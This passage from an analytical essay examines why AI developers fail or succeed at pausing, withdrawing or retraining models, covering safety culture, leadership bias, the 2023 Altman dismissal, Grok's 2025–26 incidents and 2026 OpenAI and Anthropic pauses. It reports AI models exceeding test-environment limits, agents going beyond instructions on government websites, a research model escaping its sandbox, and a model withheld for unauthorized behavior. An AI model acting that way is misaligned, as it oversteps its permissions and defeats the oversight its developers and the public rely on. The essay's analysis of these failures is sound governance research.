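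These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. The assessors acknowledge that a score will be too low if a company's practices are better than its document, and too high if they are worse. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its own framework had promised. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers said confidently that the agency encouraged everyone to speak up about safety, and NASA might also have scored well on a review of its written policies. The scores can therefore show which companies have not committed to a channel for warnings, but they can't show whether warnings get through the channels that exist.

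### Diagnosis before an accident

Investigators usually diagnose a bad safety culture after something has gone wrong, when the diagnosis is suspiciously easy to make. If they judge a culture only by whether accidents happened, the concept can't explain why accidents do or don't happen.

Outsiders criticized the space shuttle program before both of its accidents. A safety panel told NASA in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle because it was still experimental, and another team repeated the warning in 1999. Problems in the program's safety culture were therefore visible in advance to people who looked. But nobody has counted the organizations that received similar criticism and never had a serious accident, so we don't know how well such warnings predict accidents.

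A second objection is that a company can't simply install a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues argue this about several popular remedies. Appointing an official critic, for example, does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality, or if the critic has no access to information and no influence over decisions. Documentation can also become a ritual. Reason likewise observes that safety cultures develop gradually, in response to past events, the character of the leadership and the mood of the workforce.

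Both points are stronger objections to simple remedies than to the concept. A company can't order its staff to trust their managers, but it can change how it handles warnings. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object makes a difference only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive. Otherwise, the people who want to proceed can reopen the argument every time.

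Large technology companies keep their websites running with a rule that does not depend on managers being unusually receptive to bad news on the day. A company sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate over a period. For instance, a promise to be available 99.9 percent of the time allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they have to explain their decision in a written review afterward.

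An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, such as automatically delaying a launch if any serious safety report has gone unanswered for two weeks. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Downtime damages the company's own business, so its leaders have a selfish reason to keep the promise. They have less reason to keep a promise that mainly protects strangers, so outside enforcement may be necessary.

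Some of the five steps can also be measured while a company is still free of accidents. The nuclear industry already combines questionnaires, interviews, observation and document reviews, according to the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments*. Its 1991 guidance also suggested tracking how many known deficiencies remain unrepaired. For an AI developer, useful figures might include:

- the time from a safety report to a decision on it, including the slowest cases
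- the share of serious reports that reach someone who can order a correction
- the number of launches and training runs that staff objections delayed or stopped
- the number of times managers reduced a fault's severity rating without new evidence

Measures of how a company handles safety warnings can mislead. A manager can achieve a fast response time by rejecting every report within an hour. If staff objections have never stopped a launch, the engineers may be careful, or they may be afraid to object. Once a measure affects bonuses, people will find ways to improve it without improving safety. Checking a random sample of rejected reports would help, as long as the checkers are not the people who rejected them.

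Drills could test the whole path more directly. Suppose a company secretly plants 40 realistic faults in test versions of its models. Staff notice 36 of them and report 32. Their managers take 10 of the reports seriously, 9 of those reach an executive, and the executive orders a correction in 8 cases. Managers take only 31 percent of the reports seriously, while every other step succeeds about 90 percent of the time. More training in spotting faults would therefore do little good, and the company should find out why managers don't believe their staff. Drills can reveal such problems before a disaster happens, but they take time, and employees may behave differently if they suspect a drill.

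### Conscientious employees and irresponsible companies

Many people at AI companies care about safety, but the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that this does not guarantee a good culture. It imagines a company that must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. A company guided only by its finances would take the gamble, because destroying the world is no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. According to the essay, the company might do so even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

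This could happen through hiring. Suppose the true risk of a project is 10 percent, but people's estimates vary widely. If the company mainly attracts people with low estimates, its staff can honestly agree that the project is safe. Resignations have the same effect. If five people in a group of ten put the risk at 2 percent and the other five put it at 18 percent, their average is 10 percent. If three of the more worried people leave, the average falls below 7 percent, although nobody has changed their mind and the project is as dangerous as before.

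Employees may also stay silent because they expect the company to replace anyone who refuses to cooperate, so they would lose their jobs by objecting and change nothing. Or a company might divide information among teams in a way that keeps any of them from seeing the full danger. All of these mechanisms weaken the first three steps, even when everyone acts in good faith.

The essay offers them as possibilities and does not estimate how strong they are. In a reply, an OpenAI employee agreed that selective hiring was "very real" and added that worried colleagues often left because they were stressed or felt sidelined. The employee doubted that divided information mattered much and thought the company rarely fired people for caring about extreme risks, but the reply predates the dismissals of October 2026. The employee also said that the company had roughly doubled in size every year and that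 groups of newcomers brought habits from their former employers, so a single "OpenAI culture" may not exist. If teams differ that much, a bad habit in one need not weaken all three corrections.

Another reply instead suggests that employees accept risks because they think a less responsible company would take over if theirs failed. This is the argument against pausing alone, applied by employees to their own work. It could persuade a careful engineer who fully understands a danger to stop pursuing a warning, so race pressure can act through a company's culture as well as through its executives' calculations.

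NASA's history supports the essay's main claim. Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through a weekend to assess the damage to Columbia, and NASA's managers believed the mission was safe. The board still held individuals responsible for their actions, but warned that replacing them would not solve the problem. It also found that years of tight budgets and schedules had shaped the culture they worked in. Heavy commercial pressure could damage an AI developer's safety culture in the same way. The damage might outlast the pressure, because staff would have learned which warnings were not worth sending.

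## The judgment of company leaders

Company leaders can misjudge a warning even when it reaches them intact. A developer might have plenty of cash, no close rival and staff who report faults honestly, yet leave a dangerous model on sale because its chief executive finds the evidence unconvincing. In the decision rule, the chief executive receives the engineers' estimate of 5 percent but acts as if it were 1 percent. The same few people usually decide on pauses, large withdrawals and expensive retraining, so their habits of judgment can weaken all three.

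Leadership judgment is how the few people who lead a company weigh risk, cost and evidence. It is also the easiest cause to blame after a disaster. The best evidence of bad judgment would be a written record of what leaders expected before they knew the result, but outsiders seldom see one.

### Overconfidence, escalation and motivated reasoning

Overconfidence means being more certain of one's estimates than one's record justifies. A leader who is 90 percent sure of each of 20 forecasts should get about two wrong. One who gets six wrong is probably overconfident.

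Such a leader needs more evidence than others before acting. Take two executives at the invented company with $200 billion at stake, where retraining is worthwhile above a 1.5 percent chance of disaster, pausing above 2 percent and withdrawal above 3 percent. One initially gives a fault a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster. The other has great faith in the company's engineers and starts at 0.1 percent. A test then produces a result that is five times as likely if the fault is dangerous as if it is harmless. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first executive's estimate rises to 4.8 percent, which justifies any of the corrections. The second's rises to only 0.5 percent, which is too low to justify any of them. A second independent result of the same kind raises the confident executive's estimate to 2.4 percent, enough to retrain or pause, and a third raises it to 11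 percent, enough to withdraw. If the initial faith was unjustified, overconfidence has delayed retraining and pausing by one test result and withdrawal by two.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked people to play an executive choosing which of two product lines would receive $10 million for development. Others read that somebody else had already made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. People gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves, although both groups saw the same figures.

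Later experiments have had conflicting results on how reliable this effect is. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of the effect. Participants favored whichever line was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, Staw had asked those who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out, partly because writing might improve people's memory of the facts. Chief executives often have to justify their choices to directors, staff and investors, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

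*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) describes another experiment, in which people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and it had lost money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw's result. It is therefore plausible that an executive would escalate commitment to a failing decision, but this should not be assumed.

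An executive who is escalating their commitment to a past decision miscounts the cost of correcting it by including money already spent. Suppose the hypothetical company has spent $9 billion on a training run when it finds the fault that would cost $3 billion to retrain away. The $9 billion is gone either way, so the correction costs $3 billion, well below the expected loss of $10 billion. An executive unwilling to waste the earlier spending treats the cost as $12 billion and refuses. This becomes a common cause if one person approved the training run, the product launch and the schedule, and now has to decide whether to reverse each of them. If three people made those decisions, each may resist reversing their own, and replacing one of them would not help with the other two.

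Motivated reasoning means holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence. An executive might accept a reassuring test result after one run but order four repeats of a test with an alarming result. A particularly convenient belief for leaders of AI companies is that their own company must stay ahead because it is the most careful. This belief underlies the case against pausing while competitors continue, and it lets leaders see their personal ambition as a duty.

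Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left, showed how differently leaders can judge themselves and their rivals. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the court the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to make money from it. Musk's own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, and OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Sam Altman testified that Musk's demand for complete control in 2017 had made him "extremely uncomfortable", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Both men were trying to win the case, so their testimony may not reflect what they believed.

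These errors can all lead to the same refusal, but a board might be able to tell them apart by showing its chief executive a set of test results without at first revealing which company's model produced them. An overconfident executive would be too certain about any model. One prone to motivated reasoning would become more lenient on learning that the model was the company's own. One prone to escalating commitment would be lenient mainly toward projects he or she had personally approved. Boards could respond to overconfidence by checking executives' forecasts against outcomes, but for the other errors they would need someone without the same stake to judge the evidence.

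### Stock options and product recalls

The way a board pays its chief executive can also affect how much risk he or she accepts. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If a project is equally likely to raise a company's share price from $100 to $130 or lower it to $60, a shareholder loses $5 a share on average. An executive with options to buy at $100 gains $30 a share if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, so he or she gains $15 a share on average. Options can therefore shrink the loss, L, that the executive personally feels, whichever correction is being considered.

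*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) tested whether paying chief executives in stock options is associated with unsafe products. The study covered 386 chief executives of public companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, such as makers of food, medicines and medical devices, from 2004 to 2011. It measured options as a share of each executive's pay over two years and counted serious product recalls in the following year. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. According to a press account quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent. If that is a relative increase, a 10 percent chance of a recall would rise to 13.5 percent.

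The result is a correlation, and it may arise because boards that want a daring strategy choose both a daring executive and a pay package full of options. Recalls are also a poor measure of correction. A recall happens only if a product has a fault and somebody decides to withdraw it, so a company that hides its faults will have fewer recalls than an equally careless one that admits them. The study is therefore evidence that options encourage mistakes, but little evidence about whether they discourage executives from correcting those mistakes.

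It also fits the best-known AI leaders badly. Gilroy (2015), in a University of Notre Dame article about the study, reports that options had weaker effects on long-serving executives and almost none on founders. Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are all co-founders. Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he told the court that he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator. The researchers suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. That attachment could make founders careful about defects but also reluctant to stop the company's main project.

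### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, but when she tried to bring Altman back, it replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). By the end of Monday, November 20, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned five days after he was dismissed, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

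Murati supported Altman out of concern for OpenAI rather than trust in him. She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She later testified that he had said opposite things to different people and had undermined her. Employees had money at stake because the company was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Some may have signed for that reason, and others because the board had acted suddenly and explained very little.

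Accounts differ on how much the dismissal had to do with safety. OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had the power to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had not investigated fully.

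*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* nevertheless lists a skipped safety review among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that this model posed no great risk but that the company needed to set good precedents. Murati also testified that Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the court that he believed he was trustworthy. The accounts may be compatible, since a skipped review can damage directors' trust even if they don't think the model is dangerous. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*),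 but the verdict did not decide which witness was right about 2023.

The board had the legal power to overrule its chief executive, but it couldn't make the decision last once employees and Microsoft opposed it. Dismissal is also a blunt way to force a correction. Suppose a board can withdraw a model only by firing a chief executive who refuses to do so, and the firing has a 20 percent chance of destroying a company worth $100 billion. That risk adds $20 billion to the expected cost of the withdrawal, twice the expected loss from each fault in the worked example. It would add the same amount to the cost of forcing a pause or retraining.

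But the directors in 2023 were not trying to order a correction, and they did not show their staff evidence of a specific danger. A board that published alarming test results and asked for a four-week pause might keep most of its employees. The episode is good evidence that formal authority can fail, but we can infer little from it about how staff would react to a well-documented safety decision.

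### Grok in July 2025 and January 2026

xAI, which Musk founded and runs, makes the chatbot Grok and operates it on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X, and removed an instruction that had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The following day, the company launched a new model, Grok 4, which Musk presented.

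On July 12, xAI apologized and blamed a change in the code around the chatbot, which had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, repairing the code was the right correction, and xAI had no need to retrain the model or hold back the next one. When Grok 4 came out, outsiders could not check whether the model was at fault, because xAI did not explain the failure until three days later and had not published the safety documentation it had promised in its own framework.

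In the second episode, which began in late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

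xAI stopped the July posts within about a day but took roughly two weeks to impose the broader restriction on images. The image function was popular, and an overconfident leader, a revenue motive or a slow engineering fix could each explain the delay. Musk wrote in July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so he was following the problem. The company's public statements did not name who approved the July code change, the image function or either set of restrictions. Musk is responsible for xAI as its chief executive, but these statements do not show which decisions he made himself.

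### How the four causes feed one another

Leaders help create the pressures that later constrain them. Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Even if he was right, the amount OpenAI needed depended on how fast its leaders wanted to build. Investors who supply that money expect growth, so the leaders' earlier judgment about speed leaves the company dependent on revenue. A leader's distrust of rivals can also intensify the race. Musk distrusted OpenAI but still founded xAI, which gave every other developer one more competitor.

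Leaders shape a company's safety culture through the targets they set and the people they promote. When the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent, anyone proposing a less agreeable model knew that goal would be an obstacle. If leaders promote a manager who launched on time over one who delayed a launch to repair a fault, colleagues will learn which choice leaders value more, even if no one says so. When Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, by her account, people there often discussed safety. She testified that the company became more focused on products, and she left in 2024 after it disbanded her team. Departures like hers can leave executives with fewer people likely to challenge them.

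Commercial and organizational pressures also shape who leads a company and how they judge. A company that needs revenue may promote the executive who is best at raising it, and a chief executive who hears only softened warnings will become overconfident even if not naturally inclined to be. Rivals' launches give leaders reasons for conclusions they already prefer.

These links make it more likely that all four causes appear together. In a hypothetical industry, each cause is present at 20 percent of companies. If the causes were independent, all four would occur together at 0.16 percent of companies. If instead the 20 percent of companies with poor leadership had a 60 percent chance of each of the other three causes, and the rest had a 10 percent chance, each cause would still be present at 20 percent of companies, but all four would occur together at 4.3 percent, 27 times as many.

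Removing one pressure may achieve less than expected, because a company's leaders can recreate it. A chief executive who receives $50 billion in spare cash can commit it to new computers within a year, leaving the company with as little financial slack as before. Leaders are not solely responsible, however, since a careful successor would inherit the same contracts, investors and rivals.

### When concentrated authority helps

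Concentrated power spreads one person's errors, but it can also make corrections very fast. A determined chief executive can stop a training run, withdraw a product and order retraining in one afternoon, without persuading a committee. A leader with secure control can also accept a fall in the share price that would frighten a hired manager, which is one argument for letting founders keep a majority of the votes. Altman publicly defended OpenAI's pause in August 2026 even though the company was losing money and its rivals were still training.

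Dividing authority can help or hurt, depending on whether each person can order a correction alone or needs the others' approval. Suppose three executives each recognize a necessary correction 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. If all three must approve it, the company makes the correction only 51 percent of the time, which is worse than leaving the decision to one of them. If any one of them can order it, the company makes the correction 99 percent of the time. But if each executive also wrongly sees a need for correction 5 percent of the time, the company then makes an unnecessary one 14 percent of the time. The benefit also shrinks if the executives' judgments are not independent, for example because they all owe their jobs to the same chief executive.

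Concentrated authority should work best when the danger is obvious, time is short and the correction does not discredit the leader's plans. Grok's antisemitic posts met at least the first two conditions. Concentrated authority should work worst when the evidence is ambiguous and the leader has staked money or reputation on the project, as with a slowly growing fault in the company's most important model. A developer's first response to an emergency will therefore often be better than its later decision about whether the danger has passed.

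That difference suggests separating the decision to stop from the decision to restart. A company could let the chief executive, or any of several senior people, order an immediate halt, but require the agreement of someone who did not approve the original project before work resumes. Dunegan tested remedies for escalation in a working organization instead of with students, and found conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. The person who must agree to a restart still needs enough authority to refuse when the chief executive wants one.

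## Whether the three decisions have failed together

If organizational common causes are important, a company's failures in correction decisions should cluster. A developer that wrongly keeps a dangerous model on sale should be more likely, in the same period, to start training the next model too soon or to patch a fault that needs retraining. Successes should cluster too, because a company without those causes will get most of its decisions right. The pattern should change when the company's finances, habits or leaders change.

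Clusters of failures are much better evidence of a shared pressure than clusters of successes. The invented two-state company was about 34 times as likely as a company with independent failures to get all three decisions wrong, but only slightly more likely to get all three right. An observer who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind would put the probability of a shared pressure at 97 percent after three failures, 53 percent after three successes, and 36 percent after a mixture.

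Most of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and November 2026 look like successes. Even if all of them were right, they could do little to confirm the common-cause claim. They are more useful for showing how strong the shared pressures can be.

### Corrections at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the earliest case, OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods, and staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI said in a July statement that it had paused access, written new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The company therefore combined withdrawal with retraining, although no customer was using the model.

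Later that month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its models exceeded the limits of their test environment. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), once OpenAI understood what had happened, it promptly halted all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then decided run by run what could safely restart. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

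The August slowdown over Astra began after a test result led OpenAI to conclude, on the evening of August 6, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Both the July incident and the Astra results led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed on August 18.

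GPT-6 Astra was on the market no more than five weeks after the warning. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 so many people were using the model that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The quick release does not prove that the correction was too weak, because OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for such a model, and a slowdown meant to give engineers time to build them should end when they are ready. But outsiders could not independently check whether the safeguards were ready.

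The September pause has two reported triggers. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. It halted training of its latest models a few hours later, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to the research model that got out of its restricted environment that month. Training resumed on October 1, about six days after it stopped.

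During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

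Anthropic disclosed its own delay on November 30. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model until it could do more testing.

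| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Known cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July: internal model | Unwanted behavior in limited use | Staff access to the model | Repair and new tests | Not published | Not published | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July: halt after Hugging Face | Models exceeded the limits of a test environment | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs that engineers cleared one by one | Varied by run | "Great cost and delays", no figure | OpenAI |
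| OpenAI, August 7: Astra slowdown | Test results on cyber capabilities | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Varied; model on sale by September 11 | Not published separately | OpenAI, Siddiqui |
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning pause | July incident and Astra results | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Smaller runs and evaluations | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | New monitoring, about 20% of the computing it covers | OpenAI |
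| OpenAI, September: training pause | Escape of a research model; disclosures about government websites | Training of the most capable models | Existing products | About 6 days | Not published | KQED, Reuters |
| OpenAI, September 28: GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | Release of the model | Existing products | No new date | Not published | Associated Press |
| Anthropic, date not published: release pause | Filters against misuse not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Existing products | Until the filters improved | Not published | Rojas |
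| Anthropic, November: pretraining delay | No incident; a higher standard | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research runs, existing products | At least six weeks | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work | Rojas |

Between September 25 and October 1, OpenAI paused training, withheld a model and restarted training with stronger safeguards. The decisions all moved in the same direction, toward caution. The company's announcements don't give enough detail to determine how many kinds of correction they included. Reuters does not specify whether OpenAI resumed the paused runs or abandoned one and started over, and only starting over would count as retraining. The withheld model probably needed retraining too, because its fault was in its behavior.

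No company in the table withdrew a model that customers were already using. This is the hardest of the three decisions because it can break customers' software and make subscribers cancel, while holding back a new model costs only future income. These months therefore provide no example of all three decisions succeeding together.

OpenAI's response to the July incident might include a failed withdrawal decision. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's August statement requires closer monitoring when the company trains or evaluates models of Sol's level with tools, but it does not mention restricting Sol for customers. That may have been reasonable, because the incident happened in an internal test of hacking skills, and customers may have had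 a version with more safeguards and less freedom. But if the same behavior could have occurred in ordinary use, OpenAI paused its research without restricting the product, as revenue dependence would predict. Outsiders would need the company's tests of the deployed version to know whether it could have.

### Three readings of the record

The developers' own explanation is that they accept real costs for safety. Sam Altman said in September that the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

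Some of the losses are clearly real, because computers that monitor training cannot also train models, and engineers who move to security work stop improving capabilities. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead. Gan's simulation estimates much less commercial damage from a delay of about a month. The two views are compatible if a short technical lead is worth less commercially than executives believe.

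Pausing a run may also set a developer back less than it appears to. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it turned away subscribers, so it could have found another use for any computers that a paused run left idle. Anthropic continued its smaller research runs and expects them to recover part of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduces the passage about the delay, said that OpenAI had recently lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic could slow down without falling behind OpenAI.

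Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had released two new models on November 9, so a gap in its schedule would not be surprising. Someone replied that a false announcement would be reckless because an employee would probably expose it. That makes a lie unlikely, but a company can still choose a convenient delay and describe it truthfully.

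Willingness to bear costs explains the decisions that no public incident forced, such as Anthropic's delay and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. It does not explain why developers made these sacrifices only with future models and never with products already earning money. It also fits poorly with some earlier decisions, including the return of GPT-4o to paying users and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced either way for reasons outsiders can't easily see.

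A more skeptical reading is that developers act after public incidents, act briefly, and keep their products running. OpenAI's two-week pause in August and its September pause together lasted about 20 days. The July halt followed an attack on another company, which OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The September pause came hours after an embarrassing disclosure. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to open OpenAI's conference for software developers. According to Bloomberg, Altman said he accepted the cost to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly, and a company that sells AI needs that confidence.

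This reading explains the timing of OpenAI's pauses well, but it explains August 7 less well. OpenAI slowed down a valuable model because of an internal test result that nobody outside the company knew about, and it told the public why. Earlier that week, its staff had told a security conference that they were slowing research to improve security. OpenAI also paused access to the internal model before there was any publicity about it. Anthropic did not disclose its delay until November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so it was not quick to claim public credit.

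Short pauses and uninterrupted products are not necessarily signs of bad faith either. If the danger comes from an insecure research environment, the right correction is to stop the research and repair the environment, because switching off customers' products would not fix it. Before OpenAI restarted training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. If those repairs were adequate, the six-day pause was long enough. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the patches.

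The public may also see too few decisions to tell. The table has eight rows from two companies, and most of its information comes from the companies themselves. They have good reason to announce a pause but little reason to announce that they considered one and decided against it. Suppose a company needs to make 20 corrections in a year and makes only ten. If outsiders learn of nine of the ten corrections but only one of the ten failures, the company will seem to be right 90 percent of the time when it is right half the time.

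Dating decisions by their announcements can also make them look more clustered than they were. After an incident, a company wants to show that it is taking the problem seriously, so it will publicize cautious steps it would otherwise not have mentioned. Amodei's essay disclosed a delay, a release pause, a limit on internal use and a transfer of staff on the same day, although the company had made these decisions over a longer period.

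The small sample calls for caution about rates and correlations, but a few clear cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim. OpenAI paused training twice in the same quarter, while it was losing money and its rivals were still releasing models. Altman had said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Race pressure and revenue dependence therefore do not always prevent a developer from correcting. They might still prevent long pauses or withdrawals of profitable models. We can't tell, because nobody has seen OpenAI or Anthropic face a clear need for either in these months.

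I think the skeptical reading best explains when OpenAI announced its pauses, while the developers' own account better explains the decisions that began with internal tests. Neither can establish how the companies behave without outside scrutiny.

### One alarm, several decisions

Even a perfect record of clustered decisions would not prove that the cause was organizational. Suppose the company in the worked example believes that each of its three faults has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, so it makes no corrections. Then one test shows that its models can do far more harm than anyone thought, and the company raises its estimate for each fault to 5 percent. Retraining, pausing and withdrawal all become worthwhile on the same day, although the company's finances, culture and leaders have not changed.

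A shared technical warning could therefore have produced the cluster of September 2026. A shared gap in testing could also produce a cluster of failures. If a company's tests all miss the same dangerous behavior, even careful leaders will see no reason to pause, withdraw or retrain.

Unlike an internal cause, an alarm of this kind can ordinarily also affect several companies at once. Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks by their own models around the time of OpenAI's, although ABC News reports that only OpenAI's model had got out of a closed test and onto the internet. OpenAI was losing money and Anthropic had plenty of cash, yet both became more cautious in the following months, which suggests that at least part of the cause was external. Amodei denied that any incident caused Anthropic's delay, but the year's incidents may still have influenced what standard of safety seemed adequate.

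Political pressure is another possible outside cause. In September, according to KQED, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down. On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. If the two rivals expected the same legislation, they had the same reason to look careful.

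The technical explanation is incomplete because evidence has to reach someone before it can change a decision, and companies decide where to look for it. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. Some technical evidence of trouble had also appeared before July without leading to a halt, so the timing of the response also depended on which signs the company monitored and how seriously staff followed them up.

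Leaders can respond to how vivid an event is as well as to what it proves. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that feeling made him more cautious about every decision, then leadership judgment is an organizational cause of the cluster, and in this case it favored safety. Such caution would probably fade with the memory of the shock even if the fault remained, as vigilance fades at nuclear plants after an incident, whereas caution based on a technical finding would probably last until engineers fixed the fault.

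OpenAI has since adopted a rule that could make some of its pauses depend less on anyone's mood. When the new monitoring system raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an immediate pause of the training run. Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to prove that it is safe, whereas the engineers who warned about Challenger had to prove that the launch was unsafe. If staff follow the rule, pauses will track technical alarms closely. However, it covers only training and other internal activity, so a profitable product could still stay on sale while its makers argued about the evidence.

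### Records that would separate the causes

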